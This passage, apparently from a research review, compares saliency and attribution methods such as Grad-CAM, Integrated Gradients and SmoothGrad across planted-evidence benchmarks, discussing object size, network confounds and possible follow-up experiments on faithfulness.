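| Artefacts on birds (Zhou and colleagues) | 2–4 | 1 (GradientSHAP) | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Hand-set weights (Zhang and colleagues) | – | 1 | – | 2 |
| Shapes on textures, distance (Miró-Nicolau and colleagues) | 2 | 1 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Shapes on textures, overlap (Miró-Nicolau and colleagues) | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4 | 1–3 |

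Only the model contrast between the object and scene networks closely matches the activation ranking. Integrated Gradients changes rank the most, from last in the activation data to first or near the top wherever the planted evidence is small. SmoothGrad's lead over plain gradients also disappears in several tests.

The size of the evidence most naturally explains Grad-CAM's results. A pasted object a third as wide as the photograph covers more than two positions of ResNet50's last grid in each direction, and BAM averages the scores over the whole object, so blur and grain have little effect. Rao and colleagues' grid tests, where Grad-CAM also did well at the last layer, require even less precision. With the hand-set networks, the right answer is individual pixels, and no enlarged map can be that precise.

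However, object size is confounded with the choice of network, because the only planted test that clearly favours Grad-CAM is also the only one that used a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet. Yang and Kim report that their model contrast held when they changed the scale and location of the objects, which is slight evidence against size being the whole explanation. To separate the two, one could paste progressively smaller objects into the same scenes, retrain the ResNet50, and see at what size Grad-CAM loses its advantage.

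### From planted evidence to ImageNet

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This argument is reasonable for a method that highlights an object the network ignores, but less convincing for Grad-CAM on small artefacts, because a coarse map can locate a bird that fills half the photograph more easily than a thin stripe. If Grad-CAM fails on stripes, that is a good reason not to use it to look for watermarks, but only a weak reason to distrust it on large objects.

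The hand-set networks are the furthest from ImageNet. Their colour detectors peak at exactly the colour they detect, so the derivative there depends on what value the software assigns to the derivative of a ReLU at zero. We could therefore learn very little about plain gradients in VGG16 from a plain gradient map of such a network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones and that passing their test doesn't guarantee a method is faithful elsewhere.

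Zimmermann and Loho's ranking of the two families depended on which test they used, and recent work on ordinary networks gives more reason for caution about any single ranking. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found that even switching methods within the class activation family could reverse which network looked more stable. They measured how much the highlighted regions of chest X-rays overlapped before and after fine-tuning, using 2,430 images that all three of their networks classified correctly both times. The overlap was higher for InceptionV3 than for DenseNet201 with LayerCAM (0.777 and 0.699), but lower with Grad-CAM++ (0.643 and 0.690).

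Fine-tuning changes the weights much less than randomising them does, and nobody knows how much it should change a faithful map. A stable map could mean that the network still uses the same evidence or that the method has missed a change.

None of the planted tests measured activations, so they can't show directly whether the activation ranking is right. A researcher could test this with BAM's two ResNet50s by masking everything except the pasted object, which is the correct evidence for the object network, and recording how far the late activations move. If this correct mask moved them further than a Grad-CAM mask does, closeness to the original activations would be a poor measure of faithfulness. If it moved them less than any attribution map's mask, that would be the first support for the measure from a case with a known answer.
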